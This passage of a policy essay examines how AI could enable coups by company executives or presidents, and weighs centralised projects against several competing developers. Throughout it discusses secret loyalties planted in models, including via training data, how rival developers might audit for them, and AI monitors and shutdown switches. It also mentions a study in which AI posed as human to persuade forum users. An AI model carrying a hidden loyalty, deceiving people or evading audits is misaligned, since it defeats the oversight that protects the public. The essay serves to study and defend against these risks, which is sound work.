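Davidson was not convinced. He argued that a company that has trained its AI to pass particular tests can still run harder ones it hasn't trained the AI for, and may learn from these whether the AI can deceive it. He also expected secret loyalties to become possible before AI can deceive its makers unaided, because a large research effort with AI assistance can work out how to fool auditors much sooner than a single model could alone. Finally, a company that has decided to release a model has already accepted some risk that it is misaligned,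 perhaps 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent. Davidson saw no reason why making the model loyal to the executive would raise that risk much.

Filan answered that the plotter has to plant a loyalty in the AI and also spread the AI more widely and give it more power than the company otherwise would. Davidson partly agreed. If half the army used a rival's AI, the coup might fail, so a plotter would want to get his own AI into the army quickly, and an executive worried about misalignment would hesitate to do that. But Davidson expects companies to spread their AI everywhere anyway, without worrying much about misalignment.

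Whether this fear prevents a coup depends on what the executive believes. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. An executive who agreed would find 95 per cent confidence far too optimistic and would have a strong reason to hold back. The fear would do little to restrain an executive who trusted his company's tests, so he would be more likely to attempt a coup.

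### Aschenbrenner's government project

One response to the risk that a company leader might overthrow the government is for the government to take charge of AI first. The best-known statement of this view is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He thought it quite plausible that individual chief executives would have the power to "literally coup the US government" if private companies developed superintelligence. He compared this to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. He argued that democracies put elected governments in charge of the military, and that superintelligence would at first be the most powerful military weapon. He therefore considered it radical to leave superintelligence with private executives and hope that they become benevolent dictators.

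Aschenbrenner didn't trust the companies to restrain themselves. He wrote that their special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested" and that unvetted employees could go rogue without anyone noticing. He also thought regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week. But the danger of a coup is only one part of his argument for a government project. He believed the need to stop China from stealing the technology was enough by itself to require one.

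He presented the project mainly as a prediction. He expected some form of it by 2027 or 2028 and wrote that it need not be literal nationalisation. The companies might more or less voluntarily merge into a joint venture with the government and the large cloud providers, or work for the Department of Defense as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Congress would probably provide the money and act as a check. Most of these arrangements would be soft nationalisation, in which the state controls a developer without owning it.

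*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the prediction. Aschenbrenner compared AI secrets to the blueprints of bombers and submarines, but private companies make up much of the supply chain for both. The reply also argues that the security services can protect their own secret applications of AI without taking over a whole industry.

A more serious weakness in Aschenbrenner's argument about coups is that his project would deal with the danger from chief executives by relying on checks that AI itself may weaken. He trusts the state because its courts, laws and norms have held for centuries, and generals, for example, refuse illegal orders. But he also expects superintelligence to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and AI agents to be in charge of the military before long. A general's refusal would matter much less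 if the weapons didn't need soldiers to operate them.

### What others have proposed since

Official support for a government project has grown since 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The paper supports more government involvement, mainly because of Chinese spying, but warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

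Fortune (2025) describes how Aschenbrenner turned his essay into an investment thesis for a hedge fund. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the fund grew from just over $100 million at its launch in November 2024 to more than $4 billion by the start of 2026, then lost 65 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. In a November 2026 letter to investors, Aschenbrenner argued that AI had begun to accelerate its own development and that 2027 could bring about three years of progress. He has money at stake in such forecasts, but if he is right, human researchers could soon provide little check on their employers.

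Some company leaders have also discussed nationalisation. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he didn't think this very likely on the current trajectory. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that the industry will be nationalised if it threatens office jobs while shunning the military.

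Politicians have talked more about who owns AI companies than about who commands them. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. This is far less likely to happen than Aschenbrenner's consortium, according to *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*. By June 2026, President Trump was also open to partial government ownership, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that society can't leave in the hands of oligarchs.

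A government would do little to prevent a coup just by owning shares in an AI company. If it had owned half of OpenBrain's stock but had no right to inspect the training or limit the chief executive's access, it would not have learned of the plot any sooner.

Other proposals would have the state supervise developers without running them. Fist and colleagues want the government to understand automated AI research better and to prepare responses, but they warn against a regulatory system that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND advises the United States to keep its options open through measures such as tracking who has computing power, building regulatory expertise and preparing emergency plans. Kastner wants early transparency, followed by tamper-proof oversight of everyone at these companies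 by the time AI can hide its goals. He thinks a sufficiently concerned government could stop insiders from making AI loyal to them, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment.

Aschenbrenner's objection that regulation is too slow is somewhat persuasive against rules that officials would have to write in the middle of a crisis, but less so against a standing rule that two people must approve changes to training, or against inspectors who already have access. Those measures would have made the OpenBrain plot much harder, and they don't require officials to command the AI.

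## The case that the executive branch is the greater danger

Putting a government in charge of AI gives the technology to a head of state who already commands an army. He can openly ask for AI that obeys him, instead of secretly building that loyalty into a model, because soldiers and officials already owe him obedience in most matters. People who see the executive branch as the greater danger argue that these advantages outweigh a company's earlier access to the technology.

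The historical record gives them some support. Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have withstood military coups well but look much less secure against executive ones. In August 2025 he said that Hungary was perhaps the best recent example, because it had grown more autocratic as its government gradually removed checks on its power. Still, 80,000 Hours notes that democracies rarely backslide all the way to dictatorship. The worry is therefore more that AI would let more of the leaders who start removing checks become dictators than that it would tempt leaders to start.

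### From a crisis to an obedient army

In a scenario Davidson described to AXRP, tension with China pushes the US military to deploy AI in a hurry, and the president insists that it obey the commander-in-chief, as drones already do. Critics warn that he could use such systems to stage a coup, but he gets his way because he has loyal supporters and a record of punishing opponents. Davidson and colleagues think people may dismiss such warnings as speculative when a rival's weapons seem an urgent threat. A pandemic or natural disaster could also lead to hasty deployment under emergency powers.

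Something similar could happen in the civil service. In another of the report's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI throughout the executive branch will put his directives first and make only minimal checks for legality. The press protests and some officials resign, but AI replaces the staff. The courts let the programme continue under pressure from the president. Resignation is a weak form of resistance here because it empties the posts that the president wants to automate.

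With enough obedient robots, the president wouldn't need to announce a coup. Davidson expects him to use as little force as he can, because he benefits if people still regard his rule as legitimate. He would start to ignore inconvenient checks on his power. When protesters gathered, he would send drones to disperse them, which human soldiers might have refused to do. He would dismiss or jail officials who wouldn't cooperate, and AI would take over their work. Eventually everyone would see that nobody could enforce a ruling against him.

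The president can defend each of these steps when he takes it. He can say that new weapons deter an enemy, a single commander avoids confusion, automation saves money, and clearing a street restores order. Davidson therefore thinks a president runs no risk of getting caught, because he acts openly and claims a legitimate reason for each step.

A leader who acts openly also warns his opponents, who can challenge the policy in court or vote against him while people still operate most of the weapons. Their best chance is to win the argument over whom military AI should obey. If they lose it, having better AI of their own won't help much. As Davidson pointed out, nobody else can load different software onto robots that the government controls, and an outside AI can advise an agency but has no legal authority to act for it.

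A president could still choose secrecy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* warns that frontier AI may let executive branch officials control their subordinates in abusive ways that are hard to detect. Davidson thinks an executive coup could involve secret loyalties, but they would add a technical hurdle that a president can usually avoid.

### Strategic advice without an obedient army

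A president might also seize power without loyal robots, by having much better political advice than anyone else. In a scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a head of state centralises AI development and gains sole access to a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in law, persuasion and strategy. His party wins landslide elections. He sues selected opponents, secretly attacks the country's own infrastructure and blames a foreign power, then invokes emergency powers. Finally, he dissolves the legislature and meets no serious opposition.

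Good advice could matter because executive coups tend to involve a long struggle. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that opponents of Venezuela's leader once jailed him, but he got out and still became an autocrat. A leader with a far better adviser than his opponents have might win more of these struggles.

The evidence that AI could give such advice was thin when Davidson spoke. He recalled a study in which AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum ranked near the top for persuasiveness. Filan doubted that anyone would publish the study, because the AI had posed as human against the forum's rules. Davidson expected AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, where a computer can check an answer immediately.

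This route is weaker than the military one even if the advice is superb. The president still needs people to carry out the plan, and he loses his advantage if the opposition gets equally good AI.

### What American law allows

The US Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. Orders normally pass through the secretary of defense, but the president may also command the forces directly, according to *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025), an article in the Fordham Law Review. The article describes a hypothetical president in 2032 whose AI advisers can send her orders straight down the chain of command, a system meant for crises in which she can't reach the secretary. She uses it to have a team of military AI agents kill her election opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and make the attack look like the work of foreign hackers.

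Her order is plainly illegal, and a human soldier would have a duty to disobey it. It is less clear whether a court could punish her. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional authority. Dissenting justices feared that this immunity would cover ordering the assassination of a rival, a reading that other lawyers strongly dispute. O'Keefe et al. note that the ruling could be dangerous even if the dissenters are wrong, because a president who found their reading plausible might feel confident enough to give the order.

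Human subordinates also have legal and personal reasons to refuse criminal orders. Officials swear to carry out their duties faithfully, and a later administration may prosecute them for crimes they commit on a president's orders. An AI system has none of these reasons by default. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the law imposes duties on persons, so it is unclear how an AI agent could break it. The paper proposes making AI agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties without necessarily having rights.

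Filan asked Davidson whether a robot army loyal to the president might be legal. Davidson thought it would violate the spirit of the Constitution, which is clearly meant to limit presidential control of the military. But the framers didn't plan for robots, and he wasn't confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid such an army. Filan added that the Supreme Court tends to give more weight to the text than to what its drafters intended.

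A president could also appeal to unitary executive theory, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, traces the Supreme Court's changing position. The Court affirmed the president's power to remove officials in 1926, but within a decade it allowed large exceptions for independent agencies. By 2020 it had moved firmly towards the theory. *The Dubious Theory Behind Trump's Power Grab* (2025) recounts that even sympathetic lawyers used to claim less power for the president. The Reagan White House liked the theory, but its Justice Department concluded only that the president could make independent agencies submit their rules for review, and didn't think he could tell them what rules to issue.

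The theory matters for coups because it concerns who interprets the law inside the executive branch, though it doesn't make murder lawful. If military AI must follow the law, but the president's own lawyers decide what the law means, the AI may in practice follow the president. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether Congress could require law-following AI without intruding on the president's authority to interpret the law for his branch. They think there are good arguments that it could, but they want those arguments to be airtight because the current Supreme Court is receptive to broad claims of executive power.

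### Backsliding without robot soldiers

Rozenshtein argues that AI could greatly strengthen a president without superintelligence or robot soldiers. Nearly three million people work in the federal bureaucracy, and no president can know what they are all doing. Officials can delay an order, misread it or never hear of it. A model trained on the president's speeches, posts and orders could check every memo against his preferences and predict his opinion on questions as narrow as wetland permits. Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation between Rozenshtein and Jack Goldsmith, calls such a system a presidential "oracle".

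According to Rozenshtein, a modest version of this already exists. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that asked them to accept new terms or resign. Meta couldn't prevent this use because it had released the model openly. Sorting replies is far from testing loyalty, but Rozenshtein argues that the same technology could search every email and message for dissent.

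AI could also let a government use powers that it now lacks the staff to exercise. Rozenshtein imagines a system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts a case against each of them. Congress set many penalties on the assumption that officials would pursue only the serious cases, so full enforcement would be much harsher than it intended. Selective enforcement is more useful to an aspiring autocrat, because once AI has found a minor offence in almost everyone's past, he can choose whom to prosecute. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan give the example of a tax authority's AI that picks the president's opponents for audits and leaves no record of a decision that they could challenge in court.

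Abuses like these might stay hidden longer. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) observes that the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. Government AI will have to keep secrets, and by default it won't report wrongdoing. It can also finish an operation before a judge can block it. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about automation in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

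The longer-term worry is that governments could come to depend on AI companies for revenue. Governments that live off oil or minerals often become less accountable because they don't depend on taxes from their citizens, and Davidson and colleagues think revenue from AI companies could have the same effect. As 80,000 Hours explains, even a selfish government now has a reason to keep people healthy and content, since they work better and pay more tax. This argument is more speculative than the ones about enforcement and surveillance, because it depends on AI replacing much of human work. A president who relied on a few AI companies for revenue might also have to give their leaders more influence, which would make an executive coup harder but a corporate one easier.

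None of this is a coup yet, but it could make a military coup easier. A president who has already filled the courts and agencies with compliant people or machines will face less resistance when he asks for an army that obeys him.

### Why autocracies are more exposed

In an autocracy, much of that resistance is already gone. Davidson told AXRP that the leaders of China and Russia could plausibly use their existing power to deploy loyal AI throughout society. They would then no longer need the human supporters that even dictators have relied on.

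Davidson sometimes finds the problem hopeless. Filan suggested that AI companies could refuse to sell to countries at high risk. Davidson thought this might happen anyway for national security reasons, but would only delay the problem until China could supply other autocracies. Companies could also sell AI that refuses to help with a coup, but running a surveillance state involves many narrow tasks, most of which look harmless on their own. His remaining hope was that other powerful people in these countries would recognise the danger early and outmanoeuvre the ruler.

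Although these cases are more probable, Davidson considers the United States the most important. A coup there would destroy a working democracy, and if the country also led the world in AI, its new ruler might dominate other countries too.

### Checks that companies lack

Presidents must deal with a legislature, courts and voters, whereas a company leader may answer only to a board. These checks have worked before. Rozenshtein recalls that reforms after Watergate placed real limits on government surveillance, and that lawyers persuaded the Supreme Court to restrain the executive after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Congress must also fund any robot army.

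But AI may weaken these checks. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that it favours the executive branch, which can act as one body and has the most tasks to automate. Congress has hundreds of members, who often split along party lines. Courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies, and Rozenshtein counted more than 40 national emergencies still in effect in October 2025. Davidson warned that elections may come too late. So the checks matter a great deal while a country's army is still human, as long as soldiers and officials would refuse an unlawful order, but they would matter much less after automation.

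A head of state must also get the AI from its developers. This is a serious obstacle to using AI for strategic advice on a coup, but a head of state who wants to use military AI may need only a procurement contract. Davidson thought a handful of companies could be in a weak position to refuse a government that demanded AI without guardrails, though much depends on how far governments can already pressure them. A contract can also protect the public. Davidson and colleagues note that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own, so those terms could forbid using the AI for a coup.

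Finally, legislators can build oversight into public institutions. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want Congress to fund government AI agents only if the government first proves that the agents follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether such systems could automatically obey court orders and report abuses to Congress. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and suggest requiring approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judicial veto. The approval requirement would do the most to block the military route, because the president's order alone would no longer be enough.

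Such rules are hard to pass because, as Rozenshtein points out, a president can veto limits on his own power, and polarisation makes it difficult to find enough votes to override him. A funding condition is more likely to pass, since a president who vetoes the bill also loses the money for the AI. But he could later read the condition narrowly or use secrecy rules to hide violations. Unlike a company, a president who breaks the law may be in charge of the people who would investigate him. Limits that engineers build into the AI before delivery are therefore safer than limits that depend on the president's cooperation afterwards.

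A government could avoid the problem by not using AI agents. O'Keefe et al. are sceptical of this, partly because foreign rivals might not do the same. They also think officials may need capable AI to oversee the systems private companies build. Without it, a country that gave up AI agents to protect itself from its president would be less able to detect a plot by a company's chief executive.

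## The case for dividing control: several developers, or one project under many overseers

People who fear chief executives tend to want state control of AI, while people who fear presidents want to limit it. Another view is that the number of independent centres of control matters more than whether they are public or private. A company or government project with no serious rival is dangerous because nobody else has AI good enough to find out what it is doing or to stop it.

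The number of independent centres of control can be smaller than the number of organisations. Three state laboratories that answer to the same minister are one centre, because the minister can give orders to all of them. Two private companies are two centres, unless they share an owner or depend on the same customer for most of their income. Dividing control of AI resembles counterbalancing, in which a government divides its armed force among separate organisations so that none can seize power alone.

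### Three dangers of a single project

Davidson and colleagues argue that a centralised project, meaning the only organisation in a country or alliance that trains frontier AI, would raise the risk of a coup in three ways.

A project with no competitors would make secret loyalties harder to rule out. It would soon know far more than anyone else about how to plant and detect them, so outsiders couldn't check its work. The project could audit itself, but it would probably use its own AI, which might share the loyalty it was meant to detect.

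Merging AI developers into a single project would also make access to the best AI more exclusive. Fewer organisations would have frontier AI of their own, and the project would have less commercial reason to share its best models, because customers couldn't leave for a competitor that offered better ones.

Finally, the government and the army would depend on one supplier. If that supplier's AI had a secret loyalty or a security flaw, every system they bought might have it too. With several suppliers of similar ability, the state could have one supplier's AI monitor another's wherever a betrayal would do the most damage.

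Rules could ease some of these problems. A statute could require the project to sell access, for example, or require the army to keep some weapons that don't run on the project's AI. But verification needs outside experts who understand frontier AI as well as the project does. A merger puts everyone with that expertise on the project's payroll, and no rule can quickly produce new outside experts. The same problems would arise if one private company beat all its rivals without government help.

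### One Western project or several

Davidson and Hadshar compared the two arrangements in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), where "Western" mostly meant American. By centralising, they meant either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one. They expected either step to need a lot of government involvement, possibly nationalisation but more likely something short of it. Centralisation and nationalisation are therefore separate choices. A government could own three competing developers, or it could allow only one developer and leave it privately owned.

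Davidson and Hadshar were fairly sure of only two effects of a merger. It would probably reduce racing between Western companies, and it would concentrate power, but they couldn't say by how much. They didn't know whether it would intensify the race with China or make the technology harder to steal. Their best guess was that centralising would do more harm than good because it concentrates power. They called this guess very uncertain, but they also said that readers shouldn't be very confident that centralising would be good.

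Part of their reasoning is that the government has limited attention. A president can work closely with one developer but not with five at once. A single project would gain more of the state's resources, and it and the government would become less independent of each other. This matters for coups because a developer independent of the president might refuse an order or expose a plot, and an independent government might do the same to a developer.

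Legislators could include checks on a single project in the law that creates it. Davidson and Hadshar suggest limiting its right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. They think such checks would be weaker than competition, because companies compete to survive, whereas a government can reverse a policy. They also say they have seen no plan that comes close to explaining what would stop the project from ignoring these checks once it had huge amounts of power.

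They also thought that the quality of either arrangement mattered more than the number of projects. An accountable central project could be safer than several companies under badly written rules. But both arrangements need a competent government, so a country that can't regulate several developers well probably can't run a central project well either.

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that AI development is certain to end up in one project, so comparing one project with several is still useful. Rising costs favour fewer developers, but if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both still make money. Competition law also discourages monopolies. Davidson and Hadshar worry more that one developer could automate its research and leave the others behind, which would centralise power without anyone deciding to.

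### How two developers could check each other

Davidson told AXRP that two developers would provide many of the benefits of a larger number. They would train their AI separately, using different software and methods, and each would use its AI to test the other's for secret loyalties. If one system turned out to be loyal to its developer's chief executive, that would give little reason to think the other was loyal to the same person.

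The army could also deploy both companies' AI systems together. Davidson's example was a robot that OpenAI's system controls and Anthropic's system can shut down. If someone at OpenAI secretly ordered the robot to join a coup, the order would work only if Anthropic's system didn't shut the robot down.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much this might help. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the system controlling the robots is secretly loyal to a plotter, who would then command the robots if nothing else could stop them. If a second developer's AI can shut the robots down but fails to do so 30 per cent of the time, the plotter's chance of commanding them falls to 3 per cent. If the second system fails 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 9 per cent, even though the army has paid for two systems.

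The power to shut down robots is also dangerous. In Davidson's example, Anthropic's AI couldn't make the robots attack anyone, but it could turn them all off. Coup leaders often only need most of the army to stay out of the way, so a small armed group might win while the robots stood idle. The army could reduce this danger by swapping the two systems' roles on half of its robots. Each company's AI could then disable only half the force, and the other company's AI could still stop it from using the other half. Davidson and colleagues also suggest a human-controlled off switch that doesn't depend on a neural network behaving as intended.

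Competition can also provide less formal checks. Rival developers have a commercial reason to look for faults in each other's products. Filan pointed out that employees often move between AI companies, which makes it hard for any company to keep very big secrets or get far ahead. Davidson agreed that this evens out the competition, and thought it would be useful if it kept two or three companies at the frontier instead of one.

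Mutual auditing is still only a proposal. Davidson said that researchers need to work out when a defender can reliably find a deliberately hidden loyalty, and that very few people were working on this. The answer will depend on what each side can see, and companies may not want to show competitors their training data. An independent laboratory that ran each company's AI on the other's records might avoid this problem, but someone would then need to monitor the laboratory's staff too.

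### When mutual checks fail

Mutual auditing works best between developers of similar ability. If one is far ahead, its AI may have a hidden loyalty that a rival's AI can't detect, and the army may want to use the better system for everything. In their analysis for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar proposed several limits on a leader's advantage. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its AI. The leader could also be required to offer cheap access to models almost as good as its best, and to sell other developers the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of older models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in method.

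This last rule would limit the gap in capability rather than in time, so it could still work if automated research compressed a year of progress into a month. But a regulator would have to know how capable the leading company's best model was, even if the company used that model only internally. A chief executive planning a coup would have a strong reason to hide its capabilities.

The checks could also fail if the chief executives colluded to share power, and two could reach such an agreement and keep it secret more easily than five. Even without collusion, the checks do little to prevent an executive coup in which the president openly demands obedience. Each company could audit the other's military AI and correctly report that it had no secret loyalties, because the contract would openly require the AI to be loyal to the president.

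Several suppliers may also depend on the same source. Davidson and colleagues warn that if different arms makers all use one developer's AI to design their weapons, that developer could compromise every weapon. They therefore want AI from several developers to design and control the weapons. AI that designs weapons in a hurry may reuse the same software in most of them, so a few flaws would give a hacker access to much of the army's weaponry.

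Developers that work separately may still share training data that a plotter can tamper with. Davidson told AXRP that the least access an attacker could have would be the ability to put material on the internet that developers then use for training. Two companies that collect much of the same text could both pick it up. This seems a difficult way to plant a sophisticated loyalty, but it means that models could share a fault even if different companies and staff built them.

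### Davidson's ranking

On the AXRP podcast in August 2025, Davidson ranked three arrangements by their risk of a coup. He thought that several developers regulated by transparency and safety rules would probably carry the least risk, followed by a single project very carefully designed to prevent coups. He considered the arrangement in place at the time the riskiest of the three.

He thought a good central project could improve on the situation in 2025 because it was so poor. The companies faced very few constraints, so there was hardly any protection against a coup by a chief executive. No explicit checks prevented the executive branch from demanding AI without guardrails and using it throughout the government and the army. The law creating a new project could address both problems from the start by specifying who may change the AI's training, which orders the AI must refuse and who may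 inspect it.

The ranking compares two well-designed arrangements with one that nobody designed. It leaves out a central project that a government sets up hastily in a crisis. Such a project might have neither the checks of Davidson's good version nor the competing developers of 2025, and could easily be worse than both. A government that isn't sure it can design a central project well would be safer regulating the developers it already has.

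Competition might also weaken developers' bargaining position with the government, as Davidson feared. If one company insisted on a clause against using its AI for a coup, the president could offer the contract to a competitor. A single developer wouldn't face that threat, but the president would have only one chief executive to persuade, replace or share power with.

Davidson and colleagues recommend contracts that let both the company and the government veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments. They consider this one of the more practical ways to spread influence. The veto would work much better if every developer's contract included it, since a president who met resistance from one company would gain nothing by going to the next. Congress could require this by law. Companies could also agree on common terms, but each would be tempted to abandon them for a large enough order.

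### Racing, leaks and spread

Having several developers may make a coup less likely but other disasters more likely. Davidson told AXRP that most measures against coups also help against misaligned AI, but that the two aims could conflict over the choice between one project and several.

Developers who fear losing a race may neglect safety. A race can also raise the risk of a coup, because a chief executive who wants to skip internal checks can argue there is no time for them. In their Forethought analysis, Davidson and Hadshar thought regulation could limit this, for example by making developers get a central body's approval before training much more capable AI. But they accepted that good regulation is hard, especially for dangers people have only begun to study. They added that competition can encourage companies to publish safety research and build safer products, at least where customers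 can tell the difference.

Each extra project also adds another chance for something to go wrong. If three developers each have a 5 per cent chance of releasing catastrophic AI, and those chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 14 per cent. The risk would be lower if the developers used similar methods and tended to fail in the same circumstances.

Each extra developer adds a chief executive who might attempt a coup, but it also adds a company that any other coup leader would have to overcome, and that could warn the government or help it resist. An engineered virus, by contrast, spreads even if other developers would have refused to help make it. The case for several developers is therefore strong when people with similar AI can stop an attack, and weak when a single failure is enough to cause a disaster.

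Theft is a related worry, because several developers have more security systems between them, a thief can target the weakest, and more people know enough to leak something. A single project would probably get the government's best protection, but it might also attract more serious attacks, and sooner. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. Davidson and Hadshar, who noted that they weren't security experts, thought the US government could provide or require strong security at several companies. They expected centralising to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal the technology and would have an even stronger motive to do so.

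A merger's effect on the race with China is just as hard to predict. Pooling American computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to slow down when AI becomes most dangerous. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to hold the Americans back, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. And if the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, it might find it politically difficult to use its lead to pause.

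The weight given to coup risk should depend partly on how likely other disasters are. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which they said was lower than many people's estimates, and they hadn't modelled the trade-off between that risk and the risk of a coup. Someone who had a much higher estimate and believed a single project would take more care could accept everything they wrote about coups and still prefer one project.

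Sharing access selectively could reduce the conflict. Davidson and colleagues would give AI that can hack first to those who protect critical systems, with several parties monitoring its use. They would keep AI for weapons research away from most people but have several government bodies oversee it. AI that gives strategic advice could usually be made available to the public. Recipients would not need their own copies of the model, so legislators or auditors could use it without creating another set of weights to steal.

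### One project with many overseers

If a government merges its AI developers into one project, it can still divide control of that project. Davidson and colleagues want legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments to oversee it, and no single official inside it to be able to decide too much alone. The overseers' veto powers would depend on the law that set up the project. A legislature could refuse to fund the next stage of development. A court could block unlawful orders, including orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. Allies would need a treaty that made certain uses conditional on their consent.

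One precedent for the treaty is the Quebec Agreement, which Britain and the United States made during the Manhattan Project. It barred each country from using the atomic bomb against a third country without the other's consent. Britain gave up this veto in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs. An ally that wants a lasting veto over AI would need to keep control of something the project can't do without, such as chipmaking equipment or some of the data centres.

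*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes specialised internal audits on top of normal government oversight. A separate team, independent of the people who manage risks, would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint in development. The project would also prepare a response plan for an internal power grab. The auditors could give a warning, but they would have a veto only if work had to stop at each checkpoint until they approved it. The response plan would need to be outside the director's control, since the director may be the one attempting the power grab.

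All these overseers would rely on the project for information. A legislature with no experts or capable AI of its own might approve an audit that the project's AI had written. An independent laboratory to test the project's models would be expensive, but it would replace some of the expertise that the merger took away.

### A public-private partnership

Davidson and colleagues prefer a partnership between the government and private companies to nationalisation, and they want several organisations to sell access to the AI that a central project trains. In the Forethought analysis, Davidson and Hadshar described one way to do this, in which the central project would only run safety tests and do pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The project would have to share models close to its best with several companies, which would train them further for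 particular uses and sell them.

The project could then veto the release of a dangerous model, and each company could refuse to adapt a model for a purpose its contract forbade. A president who wanted an obedient army would need at least one company to cooperate or the project to break its own limits. With five companies to choose from, finding a willing one might not be hard, so this design too needs the same contract terms for everyone.

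The partnership's larger weakness is that it would spread access widely but do much less for verification, because every company would build on the same model. If someone planted a secret loyalty during pre-training, it might survive in every version that the companies sold. The companies could examine the model, which is better than having no outside experts, but none of them would have trained a comparable one. They would also depend on the project for the next model, so they might hesitate to accuse it of anything.

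Davidson and colleagues also favour keeping different stages of AI production in separate companies. If the firms that made the chips and ran the data centres were independent of the project, they could refuse to supply it. This veto would be strongest while the project was still growing, because a director who already had enough chips to stage a coup could ignore it.

### An Intelsat for AI

Several countries could also share a project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes modelling it on Intelsat, an international organisation founded to build and own a global system of communications satellites. Earlier proposals mostly used the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN as a model, but the paper argues that AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses, as satellites did.

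Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* turns this into a plan. Its author expects most of the benefit to come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project and vote in proportion to their shares, with the United States holding 52 per cent. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

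With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could pass or block anything alone under a simple majority. If important decisions required two thirds, it could still block them alone, but it would need partners with almost 15 per cent of the votes to pass them. Partners who together held more than a third of the votes could also block a proposal. To guard against a coup, the two-thirds rule would have to cover changes to the AI's instructions, military uses and decisions about who gets access.

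A president could ignore the votes and send troops to the data centres, so the plan also divides control of the computing power and the model weights. If running the best model needed equipment that only an ally held, the ally could enforce its veto even if the president ignored the vote. This might fail if the equipment on American soil was already enough to carry out a coup.

The plan is in tension with Davidson and Hadshar's earlier conclusion that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good. It would create the monopoly they feared, but give several governments a share of control. The partner governments would then have to do the work that competing developers would otherwise do, including searching the AI for secret loyalties. Without their own experts and the right to inspect the training, they would be voting on reports they couldn't check.

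### A coalition of democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers which countries should belong to such a project. It starts from the possibility that the first project to build AGI quickly gains enough of an advantage to become, in effect, a world government. The note argues that taking this possibility seriously makes a project run by several democracies more attractive, but it doesn't claim that one would be best overall.

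Its main argument for a coalition over a project run by one government is that the other members could oppose a member that became more authoritarian. It would exclude authoritarian countries from formal power, partly because support for autocracy is widespread. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join a project, 31 per cent did, so a coalition would still have to plan for one of its own members becoming a dictatorship.

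The note proposes fixed votes, with more for larger countries. If votes followed population, a member could take control by rapidly creating digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. But with fixed votes, a member whose leader abolished elections would keep its share, which is a drawback for preventing coups. The founding treaty would need a rule for suspending that member, and the others would need a way to enforce it.

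The arrangement would also expire after a set number of years, and the members would then have to renegotiate it. This would let them correct mistakes and avoid settling the government of the world in a hurry. But whoever controlled the AI when the term ended could refuse to negotiate. The expiry date gives members a veto only if the project can't keep running without their renewed consent, for example because some of them would switch off data centres it needs.

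Fewer outsiders would also be able to restrain a coalition. If one country builds AGI alone, others might threaten war or cut off vital parts for making chips until they get access to the model. According to the note, such pressure is less likely to succeed against a coalition, which would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. An ally that makes equipment the leading developer can't replace would be worse off joining if it gave up that leverage for a minority of the votes.

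## Can boards and shareholders restrain a company's leader?

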